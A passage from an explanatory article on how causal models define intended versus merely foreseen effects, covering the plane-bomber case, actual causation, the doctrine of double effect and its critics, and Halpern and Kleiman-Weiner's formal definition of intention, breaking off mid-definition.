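# Intended and merely foreseen effects: causal definitions of intent and path-specific objectives

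## The distinction, and the causal models used to draw it

People who act to achieve a goal usually cause other outcomes too. An outcome is intended if it was part of the agent's reason for acting, either as the end or as a means to it. A foreseen side effect is an outcome the agent expected but that was not part of that reason. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it, and criminal courts have to decide whether a murder conviction requires intent or only foresight. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether the same distinction can be made for a machine that maximises a reward.

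Much of this recent work uses causal models, which show what depends on what in the agent's situation and can be used to work out how the agent would have chosen if some outcome had been outside its control. The path-specific objective, a proposal for training AI systems, uses the same models. It counts only some of the causal paths from a system's action to its reward, so that the system has no reason to use certain parts of the world, such as a user's opinions, as a means.

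A standard case appears in *Reform of Offences against the Person* (2015), a report by the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. Someone places a bomb on an aircraft to collect on the insurance. The bomber knows that the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes, but killing them is not the bomber's purpose. Williams (1987) recalls in *Oblique Intention* that Lord Hailsham used the example in the murder case *Hyam* and had found it in an earlier Law Commission report, whose "unsung source" was a book Williams had published in 1965.

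*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) turns the case into a formal model. In Ashton's version, the bomber owns the plane and could have gone shopping instead. The Law Commission's bomb had only a 50% chance of exploding, but Ashton starts with a world in which the bomb is certain to explode, the insurer to pay and everyone on board to die. Most people would say that the owner intends the payout and only foresees the deaths. An English court can still convict the owner of murder, through the doctrine of oblique intent. The same explosion causes both results with equal certainty, and the owner knows this, so a definition of intent needs some other way to distinguish the payout from the deaths.

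### The plane bomber as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and a random background term. For the plane bomber, five variables are enough, each equal to 1 if the event it represents happens and 0 if it does not.

| Variable | What it stands for | Equation | If the owner bombs | If the owner shops |
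|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | The owner places the bomb | The owner's choice | 1 | 0 |
| $S$ | The owner goes shopping | $S = 1 - B$ | 0 | 1 |
| $E$ | The plane explodes | $E = B \times U_E$ | 1 | 0 |
| $I$ | The insurer pays | $I = E \times U_I$ | 1 | 0 |
| $D$ | The people on board die | $D = E \times U_D$ | 1 | 0 |

(Ashton has one more variable, for the bomb's being on the plane. It always equals $B$, so nothing is lost without it.)

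The background terms $U_E$, $U_I$ and $U_D$ stand for everything the model does not describe, such as the state of the detonator or the solvency of the insurer. Each is either 0 or 1, and an assignment of values to all three is called a context, or setting. The last two columns of the table hold in the context where all three equal 1. Given the context and the owner's choice, we can find the values of the other variables by solving the equations in order. This requires the model to be acyclic, meaning that no variable depends on itself, even indirectly. Most of the literature accepts this restriction, including *Unintended Consequences* (2026).

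A probability distribution over contexts represents uncertainty. The probability of an outcome is the total probability of the contexts in which the equations produce it. In a model of the Law Commission's unreliable bomb, $U_E$ equals 1 with probability 0.5, and the other two background terms stay at 1. If the owner places the bomb, the payout and the deaths each have a probability of 0.5.

The causal graph omits the details of the equations and shows only which variables appear in each one. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the second one's equation includes the first. Here the arrows are $B \to S$, $B \to E$, $E \to I$ and $E \to D$. The explosion causes both the payout and the deaths, but no arrow joins the deaths to the payout. This reflects a factual claim that the insurer pays for the lost aircraft, not for the deaths. If the owner had instead insured the passengers' lives,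 there would be an arrow from $D$ to $I$, and the deaths would be on a causal path to the payout.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing that variable's equation with the value and leaving every other equation alone. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows Judea Pearl in writing this as $do(X = x)$. Suppose the owner places the bomb and an intervention sets $D$ to 0, as if every passenger had been saved. The plane still explodes and the insurer still pays, because neither equation contains $D$. An intervention can affect only variables further along the arrows, but an observation can also be evidence about earlier ones. In the certain version of the case, learning that nobody died would show that there had been no explosion, and so no payout.

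Interventions let us define the value a variable would have had under the other action. The payout is $I_{B=1}$ if the owner bombs and $I_{B=0}$ if the owner shops, in the same context. Because the context is fixed, comparing the two gives a counterfactual about one particular occasion. The detonator, the insurer and the passengers are as they were, and only the owner's choice differs.

A nested counterfactual uses one such value in another intervention. Running the model with $B = 1$ gives a payout of 1. We then run it again with $B = 0$, but replace the payout's equation with that value. In the resulting hybrid world, the owner goes shopping, the plane lands safely, nobody dies, and the owner still receives the payout. No choice available to the owner would produce this world, but the model fully determines it.

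Everitt and colleagues explain the construction with a recommender system that picks posts for a user. The posts affect the user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect how much the user clicks. One can then ask how often the user would click on a default post if they held the opinion that a different post would have produced. In this hybrid world, the different post affects clicks only through the user's opinion. Both the definitions of intent and the path-specific objectives depend on such hybrid worlds.

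### Decisions, policies and utilities

So far $B$ is an ordinary variable, and nothing in the model explains why the owner would set it to 1. Explaining that requires adding preferences. In the plane case, the owner's total utility is the sum of 100 for the payout, 1 for going shopping and −50 for the deaths. Bombing yields 100 − 50 = 50 and shopping yields 1, so the owner bombs. Ashton leaves the value of the deaths open and requires only that it be negative, which fits an owner who would much rather the passengers lived. Any negative value above −99 would still make bombing the better choice.

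A structural causal influence model adds an agent's decisions and utilities to a structural causal model. Everitt and colleagues, who credit the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, sort the variables into three groups. Decision variables belong to the agent, utility variables take real numbers as values and don't affect other variables, and the remaining variables describe the rest of the world. At first, every variable except the decisions has an equation. The agent then supplies the equation for a decision. This equation is the agent's policy, a rule that gives a decision for each possible observation. An arrow into a decision therefore means that the agent sees the variable at the other end before choosing. Once the policy is in place, every variable has an equation and the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

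The plane owner observes nothing relevant, so the only deterministic policies are to bomb and to shop. Now suppose that the bomb works with probability 0.5 and that the owner can test it first. There are then four deterministic policies, and the expected utility of each is its average utility over contexts, weighted by their probabilities. Always bombing gives 25, never bombing gives 1, and bombing only if the bomb is a dud gives 0.5. Bombing only if the bomb works gives 25.5, slightly more than always bombing, because the owner goes shopping when the bomb is a dud. This policy is optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected utility.

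Influence diagrams, the older graphs from which these models were developed, were used to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what a system will do once training has optimised it for some objective. They consider only a single decision, but choosing a whole policy for a long task can count as one.

Adding up utilities gives a score even to worlds that the equations never produce by themselves. In the hybrid world above, where the owner shops and the money arrives anyway, the score is 101. Ashton is uneasy about this and asks whether the owner should get the utility of a payout in the impossible situation where there has been no explosion, and if so, whether causal information has slipped into the utility function. The additive form at least makes explicit the assumption that money is worth 100 to this owner however it comes.

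### Actual causation

Causation alone cannot tell an intended outcome from a side effect, so the utilities are needed too. The relevant notion is actual causation, which concerns particular events ("the faulty brakes caused this accident") rather than general tendencies ("smoking causes cancer"). The law usually starts with the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a structural causal model, this test is a single intervention. Setting $B$ to 0 removes both the payout and the deaths, so the bomb caused both.

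The but-for test fails when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a standard example. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy would have thrown his own rock if she had not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

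The repair is to hold some other facts fixed at the values they actually had. Billy did not throw. Keep that fact in place, remove Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives, so her throw comes out as a cause after all. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, turns this into a definition with three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both actually happened.
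2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep their actual values and the cause is changed, the effect does not happen.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. (Dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but dropping it and sneezing does not count as the cause.)

When the set in the second condition is empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test.

The condition allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Earlier versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Pearl, also allowed values the variables never had. In the variant where both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, this threatened to make Billy's throw a cause as well, because the bottle's breaking depends on his throw if Suzy's is set to not happening. The earlier versions needed an additional, rather intricate condition to exclude it. The 2015 definition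 excludes it without that condition, once the model includes variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock is held to its actual value of not hitting, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle breaks whichever variables are held at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

The definition of causation is still disputed. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, only that it is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the Halpern–Pearl account as still the most influential, in a field where counterexamples and new proposals keep appearing. Beckers (2025) offers a rival in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, which looks for but-for dependence in simplified versions of the model that ignore the backup.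 The two approaches have much in common, though. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) summarizes the Halpern–Pearl idea as but-for causation conditional on some suitable further fact, and Beckers's proposal is another way to exclude the backup. The choice between them matters little for the study of intent, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that another counterfactual definition of causation could replace theirs without affecting their definition of intention.

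In the plane example, a more refined notion of causation doesn't distinguish the payout from the deaths either. If the owner had an accomplice who would have planted the bomb had the owner lost his nerve, the but-for test would fail for both the payout and the deaths. If we then hold fixed the fact that the accomplice did nothing, the owner's act is again a cause of both.

### Why the definition has to mention reasons

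A general argument supports that result. In the version of the case where everything is certain, swapping the letters $I$ and $D$ throughout the equations leaves the model unchanged. Each variable has the explosion as its only cause besides background, and each is certain to equal 1 if the owner bombs and 0 if not. Any definition of intent that used only the equations and the probabilities would therefore have to classify the payout and the deaths the same way.

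Varying the probabilities breaks the symmetry, but it can make the unintended effect the more likely one. Suppose the insurer pays only 60% of the time. Bombing is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 50 = 10, still better than shopping. The owner is after the payout, even though it is now uncertain and the deaths are certain. A rule that equated "intended" with "sufficiently likely" could count the deaths as intended and leave out the payout. Criminal law avoids this error where purpose is concerned. As Ashton observes, it does not treat an unlikely outcome as less intended than a nearly certain one.

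Logicians met a version of the same problem earlier. They commonly model attitudes such as belief and intention by the possible worlds compatible with them. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes "the problem of side-effects" that this creates. In many such logics, anyone who intends one thing automatically intends whatever it necessarily brings with it, or at least whatever is necessarily equivalent to it. In the certain version of the plane case, the worlds with a payout are exactly the worlds with deaths, so under such a logic nobody can intend the payout without intending the deaths. Causal models can avoid this because interventions can produce worlds that the equations alone never would, including worlds with the payout and no deaths.

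The payout and the deaths differ in the utility the owner assigns them, 100 and −50. But whether an agent likes an outcome doesn't settle whether he intends it. The explosion has no utility of its own in this model, yet the owner needs it as the means to the payout. An outcome can also be welcome without having motivated the act. Suppose the owner disliked the passengers and assigned their deaths a utility of 0.5, less than that of the shopping trip. It would still be natural to say that he did it for the money. A definition of intent therefore has to identify what part an outcome played in the choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this by asking, roughly, whether the agent would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome.

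The model represents reasons only indirectly, through utilities and the assumption that the agent maximises their expected value. Ashton calls that a strong assumption, since real agents may have limited rationality and their utility functions may be unknown.

### The agent's model and the world's

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two readings of a causal model's equations. They can describe the world as the agent believes it to be (the subjective reading) or the world as it is (the objective reading). Judgements about intent normally call for the subjective reading, because what people intend depends on what they believe. The objective reading is more useful to an observer who cannot see inside the agent and has to rely on how it behaves when its surroundings change.

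Ward and colleagues show the difference with a case familiar to philosophers. Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In the objective model, Louis's driving kills his uncle. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so running over the pedestrian does not harm his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

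The plane owner can be mistaken too. If the insurance had lapsed without the owner's noticing, the objective model would contain no path from the explosion to a payout, but the owner would still have intended the payout. If the owner believed that the plane would fly empty, the deaths would be neither intended nor foreseen, even though the bomb would have caused them. Causation still matters on the subjective reading, since Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

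Agents are often unsure which causal model is right, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent their uncertainty with an epistemic state, which consists of a set of causal models with their contexts, a probability for each, and a utility function. An owner might give a 90% chance to a model in which the insurer covers sabotage and a 10% chance to one in which it does not. The probabilities need not be the agent's own when the aim is to judge blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a doctor who honestly believes a drug is harmless and prescribes it, having been too lazy to read the warning about patients with a heart condition. To judge the doctor's blame, they would use the probabilities the doctor should have had after reading the warning.

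## Intention and double effect in moral philosophy

Philosophers distinguish three senses of intention: intentional action, intention for the future, and the intention with which someone acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). A woman who opens a book on purpose opens it intentionally. If she means to review it next month, she has an intention for the future, even if she hasn't opened it yet. If she opens it in order to review it, she acts with the intention of reviewing it. Causal definitions of intent concern this third sense. They are used to determine which outcomes of a chosen act the agent chose it for.

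The three notions often coincide, but not always. Suppose a man's job is to pump water into the cistern of a house, and he keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the Encyclopedia, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm anybody. The poisoning is a foreseen side effect of earning his pay.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that a person can try to bring about an outcome, and do so intentionally, without intending it. He imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to steer a missile into a target. Hitting either target earns a reward. The player knows that nobody can hit both, because the machines shut down if both hits are about to happen, but trying for both improves the odds of hitting one. Suppose the player hits the first target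 through skill. It seems clear that the player hit it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit it, then by symmetry the player must also have intended to hit the second, while knowing that the two intentions could not both succeed. Bratman thinks it would be irrational to have both intentions, but the player's strategy is reasonable. He concludes that one can hit a target intentionally without, strictly, intending to hit it. One has to intend something, but intending to try to hit the target is enough.

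Hugh McCann objects, as the Encyclopedia reports, that this multiplies intention-like states. One could say instead that the player intends both hits, and that the demand for consistent intentions is sometimes overridden. Causal definitions do not depend on how this dispute is resolved. The player aims at each target for the sake of its reward, so each hit is an outcome the player acts for, whatever we call the attitude.

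### Reasons and plans

The modern account of how intention relates to reasons owes much to Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention* (1957), she defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense in which "the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). Asking someone why they sneezed is normally asking for a cause, so the question in this sense does not apply. It also does not apply if the person was unaware of doing the thing, as Thompson (1998) explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia's entry on the book.

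Asking "Why?" repeatedly reveals the structure of an action. The plane owner places a bomb to blow up the plane, and he blows up the plane to collect the insurance. Thompson notes that the owner reasoned in the opposite order, from the money back to the bomb. The passengers' deaths are not among the answers, and if someone asked the owner why he was killing them, he could not truthfully give a purpose for it. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads Anscombe's book as primarily an account of acting with an intention, which makes it the natural precursor of the causal definitions.

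Anscombe, though, did not think of intentions as mental states that cause actions. The causal models are closer on this point to Donald Davidson, who in 1963 explained acting with an intention as acting on a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. With a utility in place of the attitude and a causal model in place of the belief, the result looks much like the plane owner of the previous section. Davidson later conceded that his account left out intentions that nobody has begun to act on, such as the reviewer's intention before opening the book. The causal models seem to have the same gap. A policy specifies what the agent will do later, but nothing in the model corresponds to having made up one's mind. An ideal maximiser could do just as well by working out the policy afresh at every step.

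Bratman begins with intentions about the future because he thinks the desire-and-belief picture goes wrong there. People have limited time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, so they settle some matters in advance. On his account, someone who intends to do something, unlike someone who merely desires it, stops deliberating about whether to do it and tends not to reopen the question. They also plan further, since they have to find the means, and rule out options that would conflict with the intention. Someone who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but cannot rationally intend to do both.

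### The terror bomber and the strategic bomber

In a passage of *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, Bratman describes two pilots who want to help win a war by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in it to terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried a lot about this and has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. On the common-sense view, Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, while Strategic Bomber only expects to.

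Bratman's three roles show this difference in practice. Terror Bomber's intention gives him the problem of finding out when the school is full and which bombs will reach the children in the shelter. Strategic Bomber has to solve the corresponding problem about the plant. If he looks up the school's timetable, he does so hoping to find an hour when the building is empty.

The pilots also differ in what else they can plan. Terror Bomber cannot sensibly arrange for leaflets telling families to leave, because an evacuation would defeat his purpose. Strategic Bomber can, provided the warning doesn't also alert the air defences.

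Finally, the two bombers have settled different questions. If they hear in mid-flight that the school has moved across town, Terror Bomber changes course, while Strategic Bomber continues to the plant. In a sense Strategic Bomber has also decided something about the children, namely that their deaths will not stop him, but that decision gives him no further planning to do and rules out none of his options.

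Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether the agent would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome, and the news about the school is an informal version of that question. If his bombing made no difference to whether the children died, Strategic Bomber would still bomb the plant, but Terror Bomber would have no reason to bomb the school.

### The doctrine of double effect

Bratman is interested in the psychology of the two pilots. Many moralists think that the difference also matters to what the pilots may do. The doctrine of double effect is the traditional statement of this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas observed that a single act can have two effects of which the agent intends only one. Someone who fights off an attacker may intend to save his own life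 and not to kill, and he acts lawfully if he uses no more force than he needs. Later writers turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if all of the following hold:

1. The act itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
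4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

We can check the third condition on a causal graph because it is about causes. Strategic Bomber meets it, since the loss of the plant weakens the enemy whether or not the children die. But we can't check the second condition from the graph alone, because it is about the agent. A third pilot might volunteer to bomb the plant because he hates the children next door. The military advantage would still come from the loss of the plant, but he would intend the deaths as an end.

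The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* words the third condition differently, requiring the good effect to follow from the act at least as immediately as the bad one. Taken literally, that might condemn Strategic Bomber, whose bombs kill the children directly but help win the war only through several further steps. But the explanation that follows shows that the condition is again meant to rule out using a bad means to a good end.

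Proportionality means, roughly, that the good must be large enough to justify the harm. Most modern accounts add that the agent must look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer goes further and argues that agents who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm.

These requirements are easy to overlook, and the Encyclopedia warns against reading the doctrine as permission for any harm that is merely foreseen. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he intends only to relieve the pain. The doctrine does not permit the plane owner's act either. He seems to meet the second and third conditions, since he does not intend the deaths and they are not his means to the money. But blowing up a plane to collect insurance is not a morally indifferent act, and an insurance payout does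 not justify letting people die.

Catholic tradition treats the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as absolute. Secular versions of the doctrine of double effect usually hold only that a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means.

In the standard medical example, the doctrine permits a doctor to give a terminally ill patient a large dose of morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death, but not to give the same dose in order to hasten death. Specialists in palliative care broadly agree, however, that opioids, given appropriately, rarely suppress breathing, and reviews of the research have found no sign that they generally shorten life. The Encyclopedia adds that doctors who mistakenly believe otherwise may undertreat pain.

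A harder case is terminal sedation, in which doctors make a patient unconscious to relieve otherwise untreatable suffering and do not provide artificial food and water. Chief Justice Rehnquist used double effect to defend the practice in the US Supreme Court case *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock replied that the doctrine, applied consistently, would forbid terminal sedation, because doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment intending to hasten death.

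The doctrine's standard use in war is to permit Strategic Bomber's raid and forbid Terror Bomber's. International humanitarian law also prohibits attacks aimed at civilians, but its customary rules require more. An attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Each side must also, where feasible, move civilians under its control away from military targets. The Encyclopedia notes that the philosophers' example omits any duty to warn. A pilot could satisfy all four of Mangan's conditions and still break the rules on precautions and warning.

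### Does intention bear on permissibility?

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, writes that until about forty years earlier most moral philosophers thought an agent's intention could make an act wrong. He thought double effect had probably become a minority view by the time he was writing. Some of its critics were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and so had never given much weight to the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects. The more troubling criticism came from philosophers who accepted that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good.

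Judith Jarvis Thomson was the most influential of them. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a pilot who has been ordered to bomb a town with both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks us whether he may drop the bombs, and we reply that he may if he would be intending to destroy the factory, but not if he would be intending to kill the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes. Her objection is that our reply tells the pilot to examine his own intentions when he was asking about the war, the factory and the hospital.

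Her second case is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison to give her, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her, since she needs it to live. His intention shows that he is gravely at fault, but being at fault is different from acting impermissibly. She later applied the same reasoning to medicine, in an article that Cavanaugh (2016) quotes in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*. Thomson argues that a patient who desperately wants an injection that will relieve his pain and also kill him should not have to go on suffering because the only available doctor would give it out of revenge.

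If intention is irrelevant, something else has to explain why it so often seems to matter. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon (2000) offers an explanation based on two hospital cases. In both, one patient will die without a drug. In the first, the same supply would save five others, and the doctors may give it to them. In the second, the five need organs, and the doctors withhold the drug so that the one patient will die in time to supply them. Nearly everyone thinks the doctors in the second case act wrongly, and the obvious explanation is that they intend the patient's death.

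Scanlon argues that the five patients' need for the drug justifies an exception to the duty to give aid, whereas a need for someone's organs does not. This is a fact about the situation and holds whatever the doctors intend. Their intention to obtain organs shows that they mistook the need for organs for a justification. He thinks these two points are easy to confuse because people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge afterwards how someone decided.

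Scanlon is less confident than Thomson that the distinction between means and side effects matters even to our view of the agent. What a person will accept for the sake of an end also reflects on their character, and Scanlon cites Jonathan Bennett's doubt that it does so any less than their choice of means. If Bennett's doubt is justified, we should not judge Strategic Bomber's character more favorably simply because the deaths were of no use to him.

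McMahan replies to the first of Thomson's cases that a pilot who is still asking what he may do usually has no settled intention to examine. A pilot who has already decided to terrorise the enemy might be asking whether he may bomb for that reason, and there is nothing strange about telling him no. McMahan thinks the puzzle about Alfred comes from his false belief about the drug. If a devoted husband reasonably believed that the cure was poison, it would be just as puzzling whether he may give it to his wife, though his intentions are excellent. Philosophers commonly distinguish what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given the agent's beliefs or evidence, and Alfred's case mixes the two. This seems right to me about Alfred, but the reply does not cover the vengeful doctor, because she has no false beliefs.

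Cavanaugh responds to Thomson's case by arguing that relieving pain is part of being a doctor, and that a doctor who has lost that aim towards her own patient has put herself in a moral dilemma. If she gives the injection, she commits a revenge killing, and if she refuses, she fails her patient. This explains how she could be in the wrong either way, but it doesn't address the patient's suffering, which was Thomson's point.

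In a 2008 book, Scanlon develops the further argument that permissibility concerns the options an agent can choose between, and that nobody can simply choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, answers with an example in which someone tells your friends an embarrassing truth about you, in front of you, purely to humiliate you. The truth would have come out anyway, and you would have admitted it if asked. The act seems wrong because of the person's reason for doing it, and Lillehammer doubts that any deeper explanation is needed.

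Suppose a commander has good enough reason to order the raid on the plant and can send either of two pilots. One has the right motives but would probably miss. The other is an excellent pilot who would drop the bombs only to kill the children. McMahan's position has the surprising consequence, which he accepts, that the commander may send the second pilot even though that pilot will be acting impermissibly. McMahan and Thomson therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. They can agree that the raid may go ahead and that something is morally wrong with the pilot's part in it. They disagree about whether the pilot's act is itself wrong or only reflects badly on him.

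### Quinn and the use of people

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) tried to save the doctrine by basing it on a distinction between direct and indirect harmful agency. Agency is direct when the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further a purpose "precisely by way of their being so involved", and they are harmed at least partly as a result. It is indirect when the agent either intends nothing of that kind for the victims or intends something that does not contribute to their harm. Terror Bomber's agency is direct and Strategic Bomber's is indirect.

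The agent need not have any use for the harm itself, as long as he has a use for the victim. In a causal model, the variable to examine would therefore be what happens to the victim as part of the plan, which could in turn cause the harm. Quinn thinks direct agency is not always wrong, but is harder to justify because it presumes that other people are available for one's purposes. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (Nelkin and Rickless, 2014) defends a similar secular doctrine, on which direct agency needs a stronger justification, other things being equal.

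Quinn's version also gives the victims a complaint of their own because, as McMahan presents it, people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm. Frances Kamm denies this, arguing that the terror bomber's victims have no right that he refrain merely because his reason is bad. McMahan answers that most of Thomson's allies still believe that killing is worse than letting die, and that this distinction can matter even when it makes no difference to what the victim suffers. If they accept a right against being killed that depends on such a distinction, they need some other ground for rejecting the right Quinn proposes.

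Using people is not always objectionable, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect argues that a surgeon whose patient dies in a dangerous operation meets Quinn's definition of direct agency. So does a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, if he counts as his own victim. Both may act rightly, so whether using someone is objectionable must depend partly on consent or on the hope of benefiting that person.

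Thomson doubts that using people is especially bad, even when they haven't consented. By her test, you use a bystander if you would have had no way of defending yourself had he vanished just before you acted. She then imagines a subway train heading toward a track worker. He could save himself by pulling another worker out of an alcove and into the train's path, by crushing that worker as he forces his way into the alcove, or, if there were no alcove, by shoving him in front of the train to stop it. Only the shove uses the other man, yet Thomson thinks the three acts are equally bad. Anyone who accepts Quinn's view has to find the shove worse or explain why this case is an exception.

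Whether or not the distinction between intended and foreseen effects bears on permissibility, it has a practical use. According to Lillehammer, Scanlon accepts that intentions have "predictive significance", because they bear on what an agent is likely to do. For example, if the children were moved across town, Terror Bomber would follow them, but Strategic Bomber wouldn't.

### The chairman and the environment

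The doctrine needs a method of distinguishing intended harms from side effects that does not already depend on moral judgement. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe described an experiment that raised doubts about whether people have such a method. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories, assigned at random. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits. In one story the program will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about that effect and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The program goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

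Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he did not help it intentionally. Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not do so intentionally.

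Participants also rated how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across both experiments, blame for harm averaged 4.8 and praise for help 1.4, and the ratings correlated with judgements of intentionality (r = 0.53). Knobe suggested that this difference in blame and praise may explain the difference in how people use "intentionally".

On one reading, people call a harm intended because they already think it wrong. That would be a problem for double effect, because the harm's being intended could not then explain why it is wrong. *Explaining the Knobe effect* instead argues that the asymmetry arises only if one treats blameworthiness and praiseworthiness as a single concept of moral responsibility. This has some plausibility, since people can be blamed for a harm simply because they didn't care about it, but normally have to have cared about a benefit to be praised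 for it.

On another reading, doing something intentionally is different from intending to do it. Nearly twenty years earlier, Bratman had argued that a concern with responsibility can affect which actions we call intentional without changing what we say about the agent's state of mind. The chairman could then harm the environment intentionally without having intended to harm it, much as the man at the pump poisons the household. Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, so his results do not show that people would say the chairman acted in order to harm it.

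A causal definition of the intention with which someone acts has to treat the two stories alike. In both, the chairman gives the environment no weight and the effect on it contributes nothing to his profits, so that effect is foreseen but not intended. This conflicts with how most of Knobe's participants used "intentionally" in the harm story, where profit is nonetheless stipulated to be the chairman's only reason.

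## Intending to affect a variable: the Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition

The simple test of intention is whether the agent would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, applies a test of this kind to someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine. The customer would probably still pay if the machine wasted no water or electricity, but not if it made no coffee.

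Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the same idea and use an example to show why it is not enough. Louis, who set out to kill his uncle in an earlier example, now has a cousin, Rufus, standing between him and an inheritance. He plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and going to prison at −200, but assume for now that he is sure to get away with it. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb. If Sibella were about to die anyway, he would still plant it. By the simple test, he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, which seems right.

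Now suppose that Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. If Rufus were about to have a heart attack, or were wearing a bomb-proof vest and could not be killed, Louis would still plant the bomb, because killing Sibella would gain him 50. The same is true with Rufus and Sibella swapped. By the simple test, Louis therefore intends to kill neither of them.

The verdict also changes with details that should not matter, such as Louis's risk of prison. If that risk is 30%, it lowers the expected value of bombing by 60, from 100 to 40. Staying at home would be worth 50 if Rufus's death were guaranteed, so he would do that instead. By the simple test, he therefore intends to kill Rufus and, by the same arithmetic, Sibella. If the risk is 10%, bombing is worth 80 and he again intends to kill neither. It would be absurd to clear Louis of intending the deaths because he was less likely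 to be caught.

### The definition

The remedy is to guarantee several outcomes at once. If both Rufus and Sibella were going to die anyway, Louis would gain nothing by planting the bomb. But in the first version of the story, guaranteeing both deaths also removes his reason to act, even though Sibella's death has nothing to do with that reason. The definition therefore uses only the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act.

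Write $EU(a)$ for the expected utility of the chosen act $a$. For an alternative $a'$ and a set of variables $O'$, write $EU(a';\, O' \leftarrow O'_a)$ for the expected utility of $a'$ in the hybrid worlds where the variables in $O'$ have the values that $a$ would have given them in the same context. The agent intends to affect a variable by doing $a$ if the variable belongs to some set $O'$ that meets two conditions:

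1. $EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a';\, O' \leftarrow O'_a)$
2. $EU(a) > \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a';\, O^* \leftarrow O^*_a)$ for every set $O^*$ that contains some but not all of the variables in $O'$, or none of them.

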